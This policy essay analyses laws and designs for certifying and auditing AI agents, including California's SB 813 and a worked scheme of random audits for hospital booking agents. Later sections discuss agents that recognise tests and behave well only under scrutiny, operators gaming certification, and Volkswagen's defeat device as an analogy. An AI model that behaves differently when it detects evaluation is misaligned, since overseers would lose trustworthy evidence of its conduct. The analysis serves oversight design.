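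Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, and the law creates no certified status for AI systems. An audit's only legal effect is in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can offer the audit as evidence that it took care, but the court can still find the developer careless. The clause does not favour either side, so an injured person might also be able to use an audit that had warned of the fault.

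This probably changes little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, told legislators in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company met industry standards.

AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without joining a state registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not check their own work or audit a company in which they have a financial interest. They must tell the client what they could not examine and keep their evidence for ten years. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and their existing board investigates complaints against them.

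An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor can apply the day after finishing.

The two laws also define a covered audit narrowly, as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had auditors assess whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for matters such as safety and reliability. The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot found that good procedures at a developer could not replace reviews of its products, and the same may be true here. Independent verification organisations can examine more than a company's procedures, since the state is to choose them for their ability to assess an AI system's risks.

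### How the legal protection shrank

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Senator Jerry McNerney turned it into an AI bill that offered developers much more than the final law does.

| Version | Legal effect of certification or an audit | Who approves the certifiers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | Attorney General |
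| May 2025 | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which evidence could overturn | Attorney General |
| January 2026 | None | A new state commission |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Audit is relevant but not conclusive | Government Operations Agency |

The first version of SB 813 would have protected everyone who used a certified system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing on AI, gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered damages from either the company or the developer. The analysis adds that companies would have had a reason not to look for dangers, since harm from a danger they didn't know about could not count as intentional.

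McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption, which appears in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the January version, which included the new commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) attributes the present wording on lawsuits to amendments made in July 2026. By then the bill also provided for two levels of safety standard, one for meeting the law and one for exceeding it. Legislators dropped both levels and the commission before passing the bill.

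An example shows why the strength of the protection matters. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing harm for which it would owe $50 million. Its expected damages are $1 million a year. A precaution costing $300,000 would halve the chance of harm and save $500,000 in expected damages, so the developer takes it.

Under a complete defence, a certified developer owes nothing whether or not it takes the precaution, so the precaution saves it no money. If a presumption defeats half of the claims, the precaution saves $250,000, which is less than it costs. The real presumption might have defeated fewer claims, because contrary evidence could overturn it. The enacted law hardly changes the developer's expected damages, so the precaution still saves more than it costs.

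But a certifier could have made the precaution a condition of certification. Without legal protection, this developer would pay $300,000 a year for the precaution and still expect $500,000 in damages. The complete defence would therefore have been worth up to $800,000 a year to it, so it would have accepted quite expensive conditions. It would have had a strong reason to meet the certifier's standard but almost no financial reason to exceed it. Whether the public would have been safer depends on how demanding the certifiers would have been and whether they could have anticipated the important risks.

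### Regulatory markets and lenient certifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the general case for private certifiers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. In their scheme, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government checks their results and can take away their licences.

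Hadfield and Clark would make this compulsory. SB 813 has always been voluntary, so its early drafts offered legal protection to attract developers. Supporters of the 2025 version, including several AI researchers, wrote that it would encourage companies to meet current safety standards without tying those standards to a slow legislature.

The Senate Judiciary Committee objected that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. Suppose one certifier requires $600,000 of precautions and another requires $100,000. If both certificates provide the same legal defence, the developer saves $500,000 by choosing the lenient certifier, and the strict one loses business until it relaxes its requirements. The conflict of interest is milder than at Boeing, whose employees checked its aircraft on the FAA's behalf, because a certifier has other clients and can stay in business if it loses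 one.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by licensing and supervising the regulators. The March 2025 draft provided little supervision. Certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation. Even that threat might have been weak, because Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, thought only a handful of bodies, including itself, were qualified to be certifiers. Having so few certifiers reduces competition on leniency, but it would also make it harder for the state to remove one.

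Evidence from other fields supports the objection. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose a private garage to test their car. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, which suggests they were lenient to keep customers.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of changes to pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced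 their pollution. The changes were made together, so the study doesn't show how much each one contributed.

SB 813 adopts only part of this remedy. It lets companies pay the organisations that assess them but prohibits payment that depends on the result. An assessor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, because the company chooses whom to hire. BSA, a software industry group that opposed the bill, also said it saw inadequate safeguards for the competence and credibility of the organisations the state will designate.

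Public money could reduce assessors' dependence on the companies. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The costs may be large. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. Few independent bodies could afford such an investigation without help from the company under scrutiny, although OpenAI's help doesn't show that METR was lenient.

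How the government pays certifiers also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models regulatory markets and finds that paying private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can backfire. Companies learn to behave well when a regulator is watching closely, so a good regulator ends up with no bounties to collect. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. A government can do that only if it checks some of the certified companies itself.

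### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that each agent have a verifiable digital identity and a record of whose authority it acted under, though Kroehl describes these as requirements. It also advises organisations to limit what their agents can do, keep people accountable for them, and test and monitor them. Organisations remain legally responsible for their agents' actions. Those that follow the framework get no legal protection or lighter inspection, but a regulator could later use the identities and records to create a certified tier.

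### A right of access for certified agents

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a different reward for certification. A platform such as an online shop can currently ban agents that its customers have authorised to use their accounts. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts, alleging that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that a user's agent should have the same permissions as the user.

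Under the proposal, a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated. To qualify, an agent would need the user's explicit permission, which the user could withdraw at any time. It would also have to keep auditable records, respect rate limits, collect no more data than it needs and meet security requirements. It could do only what the user's account already allows. The platform could still block an agent that was uncertified or broke these conditions.

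The argument depends on investments that companies make before they know whether a platform will admit them. Zhang and Xu use the Shapley value, a game theory rule that gives each party its average contribution across every order in which the parties could join.

Suppose a user, an agent's developer and a platform can together create a benefit worth 24, but only if the developer first spends 9 on adapting its agent. If the platform can block the agent, all three must take part to create any benefit, and they split it equally, receiving 8 each. The developer would spend 9 to receive 8, so it doesn't adapt the agent.

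Now suppose that users have an unconditional right to send agents, and that a user and a developer can create 18 without the platform's cooperation. The platform adds 6 if it joins last and nothing otherwise. Its share falls to 2, and the user and developer get 11 each, so the developer now gains from spending 9. But suppose the developer's agent also does 4 worth of harm to other customers, which the developer could prevent by spending 1. The developer doesn't bear that harm, so it has no financial reason to prevent it.

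Certification deals with both problems in this example. The developer spends 9 on the agent and 1 on preventing harm, and receives 11 because the platform can't refuse a certified agent. If the developer skipped the precaution, it would lose the right of access and its share would fall back to 8.

The numbers are illustrative, and Zhang and Xu say their own simulations do not estimate any real dispute. They also accept that the best rule depends on the setting. Platforms should keep more control where agents could seriously harm infrastructure, identity systems or other people's privacy.

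This reward limits a platform's right to refuse certified agents but does not change the audit rate. A hospital would have to admit certified booking agents, but it could still audit their bookings. It could also limit every patient to one slot, because an agent gets no more privileges than the account it uses. Without such a limit, an agent could hold a spare slot even if it had the patient's permission, kept good records and made its requests slowly. Certification would prevent this only if the standard treated harm to other patients as one of the risks an agent must control.

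A right of access also means that a certifier's mistakes can do more harm. Website owners can now block a verified bot whenever they distrust it, even if Cloudflare verified it by mistake. Under the proposal, a hospital that suspected a certified agent would need evidence that the agent had broken the conditions before blocking it. The TSA officer who recognised a convicted felon had such evidence and still went by the boarding pass. The rules would need to let hospitals suspend an agent quickly while someone examined the evidence, and to penalise hospitals that used suspensions just to keep agents out.

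## A combined scheme for AI agents, worked through

No regulator appears to run a scheme that audits AI agents' conduct less often if they pass a test of disposition. Researchers have published many of the parts of such a scheme, and a regulator could combine them, as the example below does for the hospital booking agents. Any part of the design without a named source is an original, untested proposal.

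### What the certificate covers

The certificate should cover the combination of model version, instructions, tools and operator. The closest published design is the autonomy certificate in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). A developer gives an independent body a working copy of its agent and a written case for how the agent behaves. The body runs private tests and, if they support the case, certifies the highest level of autonomy at which that combination of model, prompts and tools may operate in a stated environment.

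That certificate measures how much an agent does without its user, which is weak evidence of whether it treats other patients fairly. The booking scheme would keep the procedure but change the test. It would also cover the operator, because the operator writes the instructions and pays the fine.

The certificate should cover an agent's tools because they can change its behaviour drastically. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested two older models on 1,500 generated scenarios that included prohibited transfers. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, never gave advice that broke the rules, but with tools it attempted or carried out prohibited transfers in 63% of the baseline scenarios and 85% of the ambiguous ones. *R2A-Sales* (2026) found a similar gap in sales agents, which scored close to the maximum on static compliance but seldom completed their tasks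 safely, even when they knew the relevant rule. A certifier should therefore test a booking agent by having it book appointments as well as by asking it about the rules.

A hospital also needs to know that the agent contacting it is the one the certifier tested. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists this as an open problem. The certifier could sign a fingerprint of the configuration, a short code that changes if anyone alters the instructions, the tool list or the model version. The agent would present this fingerprint with each request. A dishonest operator could present the right fingerprint while running something else, so auditors would have to compare the fingerprint with the software actually in use.

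One agent may deserve lighter inspection for some tasks and not others. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) assigns trust separately to each skill. A sales agent might qualify leads by itself while a person handles every contract it drafts. A booking agent could similarly earn lighter inspection for making appointments but not for cancelling them, since a patient whose appointment is wrongly cancelled can lose a place that nobody can restore.

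### Starting tier, inspection floor and logs

Every new agent would start under ordinary inspection. Ayres and Braithwaite would give each one the benefit of the doubt, but that fails when an operator can create new agents at almost no cost. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that agents with little reputation should also face caps on transactions and mandatory oversight. For a booking agent, that could mean holding only one slot at a time and asking the patient to confirm each appointment.

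Some agents should never leave this tier. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses by the likely consequences of failure, and rates scheduling as moderate and healthcare as critical because clinical errors can be irreversible. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, and a rating based on one agent's mistakes will understate the harm that thousands of agents cause together. Still, it seems reasonable to offer lighter inspection to agents that book appointments and refuse it to agents that adjust a patient's medication.

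Certified agents would face a minimum inspection rate of 5%. RAND's researchers called their own minimum for airports arbitrary, but a regulator can calculate one from the fine and the value of certified status. Auditors should choose which certified agents to inspect at random and give them no notice. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits as well as audits triggered by alarms, because agents may otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

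Auditors need records. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes logging an agent's goals, permissions and settings at the start, then its actions, its decisions, and every change of state and human intervention. The paper illustrates this with a customer-service email agent but does not test it. A booking agent's log would also need the patient's request, the slots the agent held and the time it released each one. The request matters most, because it can show whether the agent took a spare slot on its own initiative or because the patient told it to.

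An operator could edit a log that only it keeps. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), an unreviewed working paper from a blockchain foundation, objects to any arrangement in which an agent plans, carries out and evaluates its own work. It proposes an elaborate set of digital contracts, but a simpler remedy is for an auditor to compare the operator's log with the records hospitals already keep of who held which slot. The logs would reveal which patients visited a cancer clinic, however, so auditors should see pseudonyms unless they need a name to resolve a case.

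### Promotion, revocation and re-certification

To enter the certified tier, an agent would have to pass the certifier's test and build up a clean audited record. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for controlling what agents may access, estimates the probability that an agent will act responsibly and promotes it when the estimate exceeds a threshold such as 0.98. If the regulator starts with no view either way (formally, a uniform prior), the estimate after *s* clean observations and *f* violations is

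(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

An agent with no violations passes 0.98 after 49 clean observations. One violation raises the requirement to 98.

An agent that breaks the rule in 1% of its bookings still has a 61% chance of getting through 49 audited bookings without a violation. The record therefore mainly keeps out agents that break the rule often, and the certifier's test has to catch those that break it less often.

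In *The Agentic Company OS*, software may lower a skill's level after a serious failure, but only a person may raise it. The booking scheme would adopt this rule because violations may go unnoticed for months after a wrong promotion, while a wrong demotion leads to some extra audits. Promotion could also come in steps, as when the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates, and random audits would continue after the last step.

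Published designs differ on how fast to revoke. *SAFEFLOW* lowers an agent's trust level at the first violation. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) uses a running average of past and new results, and revokes access or confiscates a deposit once the average falls below a threshold. Suppose the old average counts for 90% of the new one, the threshold is 0.7 and the agent has a perfect score of 1. The agent could then commit three violations in a row, each scored zero, and keep its access, because its average would still be about 0.73.

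Immediate demotion avoids this but punishes agents for auditors' mistakes. The scheme could instead return an agent to ordinary inspection on the day of a finding, and revoke the operator's certificate only after a second auditor confirms the violation. The agent can keep booking under ordinary inspection, so a false finding does little harm to its patients.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would require renewal of an agent's certification after any change in its specifications or environment, with a faster procedure for minor updates. The table applies this rule to booking agents.

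| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| New model version | Full test, with ordinary inspection until the agent passes |
| New tool | Test of the skills that use it, while other skills keep their status |
| New instructions | Short test, or a full one if they affect how the agent holds or releases slots |
| New operator | New application |
| No change for a year | Repeat of a randomly chosen part of the test |

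EU customs services struggled to reassess their traders after a single change in the law, and AI developers release new models far more often than customs law changes. The certifier could keep up by testing each configuration once and applying the result to every operator that uses it unchanged, but it would still have to check each operator separately.

### Ten thousand booking agents

Suppose 10,000 booking agents serve a city and 200 of them are bad, meaning that they will hold spare slots whenever they gain from it. The regulator can afford 1,000 audits a month. In each audit, auditors closely examine one agent's bookings for that month, and we assume for now that they always recognise a bad agent.

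If the regulator audits everyone at the same rate, it examines 10% of the agents and reaches 20 of the 200 bad ones.

Now suppose a certifier passes 95% of the good agents and 20% of the bad ones. The certified tier then contains 9,310 good agents and 40 bad ones. Auditing 5% of them takes about 468 audits and reaches two bad agents. The other 532 audits cover 82% of the 650 uncertified agents and reach 131 of the 160 bad ones in that group. The total is 133 bad agents, more than six times as many as before, for the same number of audits.

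The result depends heavily on how many bad agents the certifier passes.

| Share of bad agents that pass | Bad agents in the certified tier | Bad agents that auditors reach |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 133 |
| 50% | 100 | 95 |
| 95% | 190 | 20 |
| 100% | 200 | 10 |

If bad agents pass as often as good ones, the certificate carries no information and the regulator does no better than with uniform audits. If every bad agent passes, perhaps because they have studied the test, auditors audit only half as many bad agents as they would without the scheme, because they spend more than half of their audits on agents outside the tier, all of which are good.

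The regulator needs to know which row applies, and the audits required by the floor help it find out. With the good certifier, auditors expect to find two bad agents a month in the certified tier. With the useless one in the third row, they expect between nine and ten. If the regulator treats six or more in a month as a warning, it will raise a false alarm in about 2% of months with the good certifier and detect the useless one in about 91%. If it stopped auditing certified agents, it would save 468 audits but would no longer get this warning.

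The certifier wrongly turns away 490 good agents, whose chance of an audit rises from 10% to 82%. These agents take up about three quarters of the audits outside the certified tier. Their operators should be able to see why their agents failed and apply again.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly fail 2% of the good agents they examine, the floor produces about nine false findings a month in the certified tier and two true ones. If agents lost their certificates at the first finding, most of those losing them would be innocent, which is the main reason to have a second auditor confirm each finding.

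Repeated audits raise the chance of catching a violation, but slowly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a company with 20 data controls, of which an auditor inspects eight and notices 80% of the faults in them. A faulty control has a 32% chance of detection in one annual audit and a 69% chance over three. By the same formula, if auditors in the booking scheme recognise 80% of the bad agents they examine, a bad agent in the certified tier has a 4% chance of detection each month and a 39% chance over a year. Most of the 40 bad agents admitted to the tier would still be there after a year. The regulator can use the floor to tell that the certifier is failing, but the floor removes bad agents slowly, so the scheme also has to give them or their operators a reason to behave.

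### What clean tests can prove

Even thorough testing by a certifier cannot rule out rare violations. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 mock bookings without a violation. An agent that broke the rule on average once in 1,000 bookings would have about a 5% chance of doing this, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, then, the test rules out only violation rates above about 0.1%.

Even a low failure rate can produce many violations once the agent is in heavy use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a million bookings would produce an expected 1,000 violations. To rule out an expected total above 100, the certifier would need about 30,000 trials without a violation.

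*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) builds a general theory on this arithmetic. Tests are good at ruling out common faults but poor at ruling out rare ones. A run of 299 clean trials is enough to rule out a violation rate of 1%. A clean run of 520 trials shifts the odds towards a rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of almost 14, but towards 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not shift the odds towards half the rate by a factor of two.

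Improving a test's design can help more than adding trials. Kaur shows that a test's value depends on how differently good and bad systems respond to it. Suppose a certifier builds a mock calendar so tempting that 90% of bad agents take a spare slot, while only 10% of good ones do so by mistake. A single clean run then multiplies the odds that an agent is good by nine. By Kaur's calculation, an ordinary test for a violation rate of 0.1% would need roughly 4,400 trials to provide as much evidence. If good and bad agents took the slot equally often, a clean run would provide no evidence.

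Such a trap works only if the agent takes it for a real calendar. Kaur's formulas assume that the trials are roughly independent and that the test resembles real use. If an agent recognises the test and decides to behave throughout, all its results follow from one decision, so 3,000 clean results may reveal little more than one would. Results also vary from run to run. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations five times each on 108 tasks, and the scores for between 18% and 46% of the tasks did not stay within one band. A certifier should repeat each mock booking several times before relying on the result.

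Audits of real bookings avoid some of these limits. If the 10,000 agents make a million bookings a month, auditing 5% of them would cover 50,000 bookings and, at a violation rate of 0.1%, include about 50 violations. The 3,000 mock bookings would produce about three. The audited bookings also involve real shortages and real patients. But by the time an auditor finds a violation, someone has already lost a slot. The regulator therefore needs the test to keep out agents that violate often and the audits to find the rare violations that the test missed.

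### What the status must be worth

With certified status at stake, an operator that considers a single violation complies when

*p* × (*F* + *S*) ≥ *G*

where *p* is the audit rate, *F* the fine, *S* the value of the status it would lose and *G* the gain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a condition of the same form. At an audit rate of 5%, the fine and the status together must be worth at least 20 times the gain. With the earlier gain of 10 and fine of 50, the status must be worth 150, or 200 if auditors recognise only 80% of violations.

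The value of the status depends on how much it saves the operator and how long a revocation lasts. If certification saves an operator 15 a month, losing it for ten months costs 150, ignoring interest. A shorter ban can cost the operator as much if the status carries other benefits, such as the protected platform access that Zhang and Xu propose. Small operators would value the status less, so the regulator would need a higher floor or a larger fine for them.

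The condition can fail to deter repeated violations, because an operator can lose its status only once. Suppose auditors check a random 5% of each certified agent's bookings every month. One violation brings a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 10, so the operator is just deterred. Twenty violations in the same month bring a gain of 200. The expected fines are 50, and the chance that auditors find at least one violation is 64%, so the expected loss of status is 96. The total expected loss is 146, which is less than the gain, so an operator deterred from one violation still has good reason to commit 20.

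Logs can close this gap. If auditors who find one violation then check the month's log and fine the operator for every other one, the operator pays 20 fines and loses its status, a total loss of 1,150. With a 64% chance of discovery, the expected loss is about 738, far more than the gain. This agrees with the early tax experiment, in which auditing past years worked better than threatening future audits.

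Auditors could instead examine every booking of a randomly chosen 5% of agents, which is the same number of bookings. The chance of discovery would then be 5% however often an agent broke the rule, and the expected loss from 20 violations would be 57.5, well below the gain of 200. Checking a few of every agent's bookings therefore deters repeated violations better. Examining all of an agent's bookings is better for judging intent, because a pattern of cancelled appointments is stronger evidence than a single one. The regulator could use software to check a sample of every agent's bookings for wasted slots, and reserve its human auditors for close reviews of agents chosen at random or flagged by the software.

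### Who feels the penalty

A fine reduces an operator's profits but has no effect on an agent that has no money and may never learn of the fine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes reputation as an asset that gives agents strong economic incentives to act reliably. This is true of the firms that run the agents, but a penalty affects the agent itself only if somebody uses it to change the agent.

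*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's calculation to a model that answers questions and a second model that audits the answers. It uses "incentivized" only to mean that training makes some behaviour more likely. Penalties work by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In an experiment with a small programming model, rewards that changed during training reduced false answers by as much as 52%. An audit cannot correct a booking agent in this way if the agent's weights stay fixed after release.

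Deterrence therefore has to work through people. The operator can rewrite instructions, supervise the agent more closely or switch to another model. The penalty reaches the developer only if operators leave or its contract makes it share the fine. If an operator has done everything it reasonably could and the model still holds spare slots, a larger fine will not improve the agent's behaviour, although it may persuade the operator to stop using it. The test of disposition is most useful for these faults, which the operator can't see or repair.

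The patient may also be responsible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that a trustworthy agent can damage its reputation by carrying out a malicious instruction, and that audits should distinguish this from the agent's own failure. If the log shows that a patient lied about needing two appointments, the hospital could limit that patient's bookings and leave the certificate unchanged. If many patients of the same operator tell the same lie, auditors should check whether the operator's app suggested it.

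The auditor's incentives also matter. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, the auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, incurs a loss for each audit and incurs a further loss for flagging a good answer. If these amounts are 30, 1 and 5, the answering model behaves well (30 − 1) / (30 + 5), or 83%, of the time in equilibrium. The size of its own penalty doesn't change this, because the auditor responds to a heavier penalty by auditing less. If misbehaving is worth 10, for example, the audit rate is 20% with a penalty of 50 and 2% with a penalty of 500.

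Agarwal and colleagues point out that this equilibrium isn't stable, so real behaviour might never settle there. But the calculation is another reason not to pay auditors a bounty for each violation. The regulator would fix the audit rate in advance. Auditors would get a flat fee and have some of their work rechecked, as in the Gujarat trial.

### Copies of the same agent

So far the example has treated the 40 bad agents in the certified tier as strangers to one another. Suppose instead that they are 40 copies of one configuration. Each has a 5% chance of an audit in a given month, and the chance that auditors examine at least one is

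1 − 0.95^40 = 87%

If auditors examine one copy and recognise the fault, the regulator can revoke the certificate for all 40. If the 40 agents were unrelated, auditors would find two on average and leave the other 38 in place. A low audit rate is therefore much more effective against copies, as long as the fingerprints identify them.

Copies also build up a record faster, since forty copies need only 75 audited bookings each to reach 3,000. The regulator can pool these results only where the configurations match, and it should watch for differences between operators, because one may serve patients who press their agents harder.

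The drawback is that copies share any fault the certifier or the auditors miss. If the 200 bad agents are all copies, a certifier that passes 20% of bad configurations will usually keep out all 200, but one time in five it will admit them all. The average number admitted is still 40, which hides this risk. Audits can fail in the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the auditors' method can't detect the fault. For the 40 copies, the chance of discovery in the first month then falls from 87% to 70%, and more audits of the same kind can't raise it above 80%. The regulator should therefore use at least two methods, such as checks of booking records and decoy calendars.

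A shared fault can also appear in every agent on the same day. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that too little variety among agents makes their failures coincide. If 5,000 certified agents run on one model and all start grabbing slots after the same notice, the regulator has good grounds to revoke all 5,000 certificates at once. The group under ordinary inspection would then grow from 650 agents to 5,650, and its audit rate would drop from 82% to 14%, weakening the threat of close inspection just when the regulator needed it most.

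The regulator could prepare for this in two ways. It could limit the share of certified agents that run on any one model, though this would turn away some good agents. It could also return demoted agents to holding one slot at a time, as well as auditing them. Hospitals' software can enforce that limit as easily for 5,000 agents as for five.

### When the certificate rests on what operators declare

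The scheme audits certified agents less than others. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. Their "agents" are people or firms that claim something from an authority, such as benefits, credit or tax relief, and may lie about whether they qualify.

In Das and colleagues' model, each claimant belongs to one of several ranked categories but can report any of them, and reporting a higher category brings a larger payment. The authority announces in advance how often it will audit each kind of claim, and an audit always exposes a lie. If claim *k* pays *V*, the probability of an audit is *p* and the penalty for lying is *F*, then a false claim is worth *V* − *p* × *F* on average. They assume that when claimants could settle into more than one pattern of behaviour, they settle into the one that is worst for the authority.

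Claimants then divide at a threshold. Those whose honest payment is larger than the value of the best lie tell the truth, and everyone below them tells that lie. The authority should therefore check higher claims more often and need not check the lowest claims at all, because nobody gains by understating. Where audits are expensive, the best policy may tolerate some lying in the lowest categories. Das and colleagues also find that adjusting the audit rates after seeing the claims brings no advantage, provided that penalties rise no more than proportionally with payments.

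The two conclusions differ because the information comes from different sources. The authority that Das and colleagues describe knows only what claimants tell it, so claimants have the most reason to lie about the most valuable claim. The booking regulator has results from a test run by someone other than the operator, and a certified agent is less likely to be bad given those results. If the certificate rested on the operator's own description of its agent, as C-TPAT membership once rested on importers' descriptions of their security, the advice of Das and colleagues would apply and certified agents should face more audits than others.

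Part of the booking certificate rests on declarations by the operator, who states which tools the agent has and that nobody has changed its instructions since the test. Because the agent gets lighter inspection based on these statements, auditors should verify them often, perhaps once a quarter for every certified agent, even though they examine only 5% of its bookings. Comparing a fingerprint with the running software also takes much less work than investigating cancelled appointments.

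Das and colleagues also show how a fixed audit budget can fail. Suppose half of 10,000 operators have made no changes since their test. Declaring no change is worth 2 to an operator, admitting a change is worth 1, and the penalty for a false declaration is 4. Operators who have made changes do better by lying unless auditors check at least 25% of the declarations. If everyone is honest, 2,000 checks cover 40% of the 5,000 declarations of no change, so a lie is worth only 0.4. But if all 10,000 operators declare no change, the same checks cover only 20%, and a lie is worth 1.2, so those who are lying have no reason to stop. Either outcome can persist under this budget, and the authority needs more than 2,500 checks to rule out the second.

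The regulator should therefore promise a rate of checks rather than a fixed number, and admit operators to the certified tier only as fast as it can maintain that rate. A larger penalty would also help. A heavier penalty can harm the authority in Agarwal and colleagues' model, but it never does in Das and colleagues' model, because there the authority has committed to its audit rates and doesn't relax them when claimants behave.

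Their results assume a population so large that no single claimant affects the overall pattern, and they leave imperfect audits and small populations to later research. The first assumption may fit booking agents poorly. A single operator that controls thousands of copies could lower the audit rate for all of them by submitting thousands of false declarations on the same day.

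## How operators and agents could game the scheme

The scheme for booking agents depends on a test of disposition, a record of what the certifier tested, random audits and the threat of revocation. An operator that wants certified status without changing its conduct could try to get around any of these. An agent could also undermine the test without its operator's knowledge, by behaving better when it recognises a test.

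### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

For about seven years, Volkswagen sold cars that could detect when they were undergoing an emissions test. A manufacturer needs an EPA certificate of conformity for every car it sells in the United States, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). The application must list every device that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Volkswagen’s Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2015). The manufacturer must also explain why each one is not a "defeat device", meaning one that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason. The EPA therefore relied partly on the manufacturer's own account when it issued a certificate.

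In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the engineers could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy, so they decided to cheat. Official tests run a car on rollers in a laboratory and follow a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected this schedule and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States had this software.

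The law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 for each car without a valid certificate, or about $18 billion for the 480,000 cars in the EPA's first notice. But the chance of getting caught probably looked small to people who knew the cars passed the official test.

### The road tests that exposed it

Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University measured emissions from three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on motorways, in cities and up and down hills in California. CARB's laboratory also ran the official test on two of the cars. Slides by the university's research centre, CAFEE (2019), list the models and give a budget of about $69,000.

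| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hills | Not part of the laboratory comparison |

The Passat also averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Cold engines could not explain the gap, because the researchers started the road tests with warm ones. They had also checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. Still, the results showed only that the two Volkswagens polluted far more on the road, and the researchers warned against generalizing from three cars.

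Volkswagen exploited this uncertainty. It blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a supposed repair. CARB tested the repair from May 2015 and found little improvement. That August, CARB and the EPA told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 models for sale until it explained the emissions. Volkswagen had resisted questions for more than a year, but it admitted to the defeat device within weeks, on 3 September.

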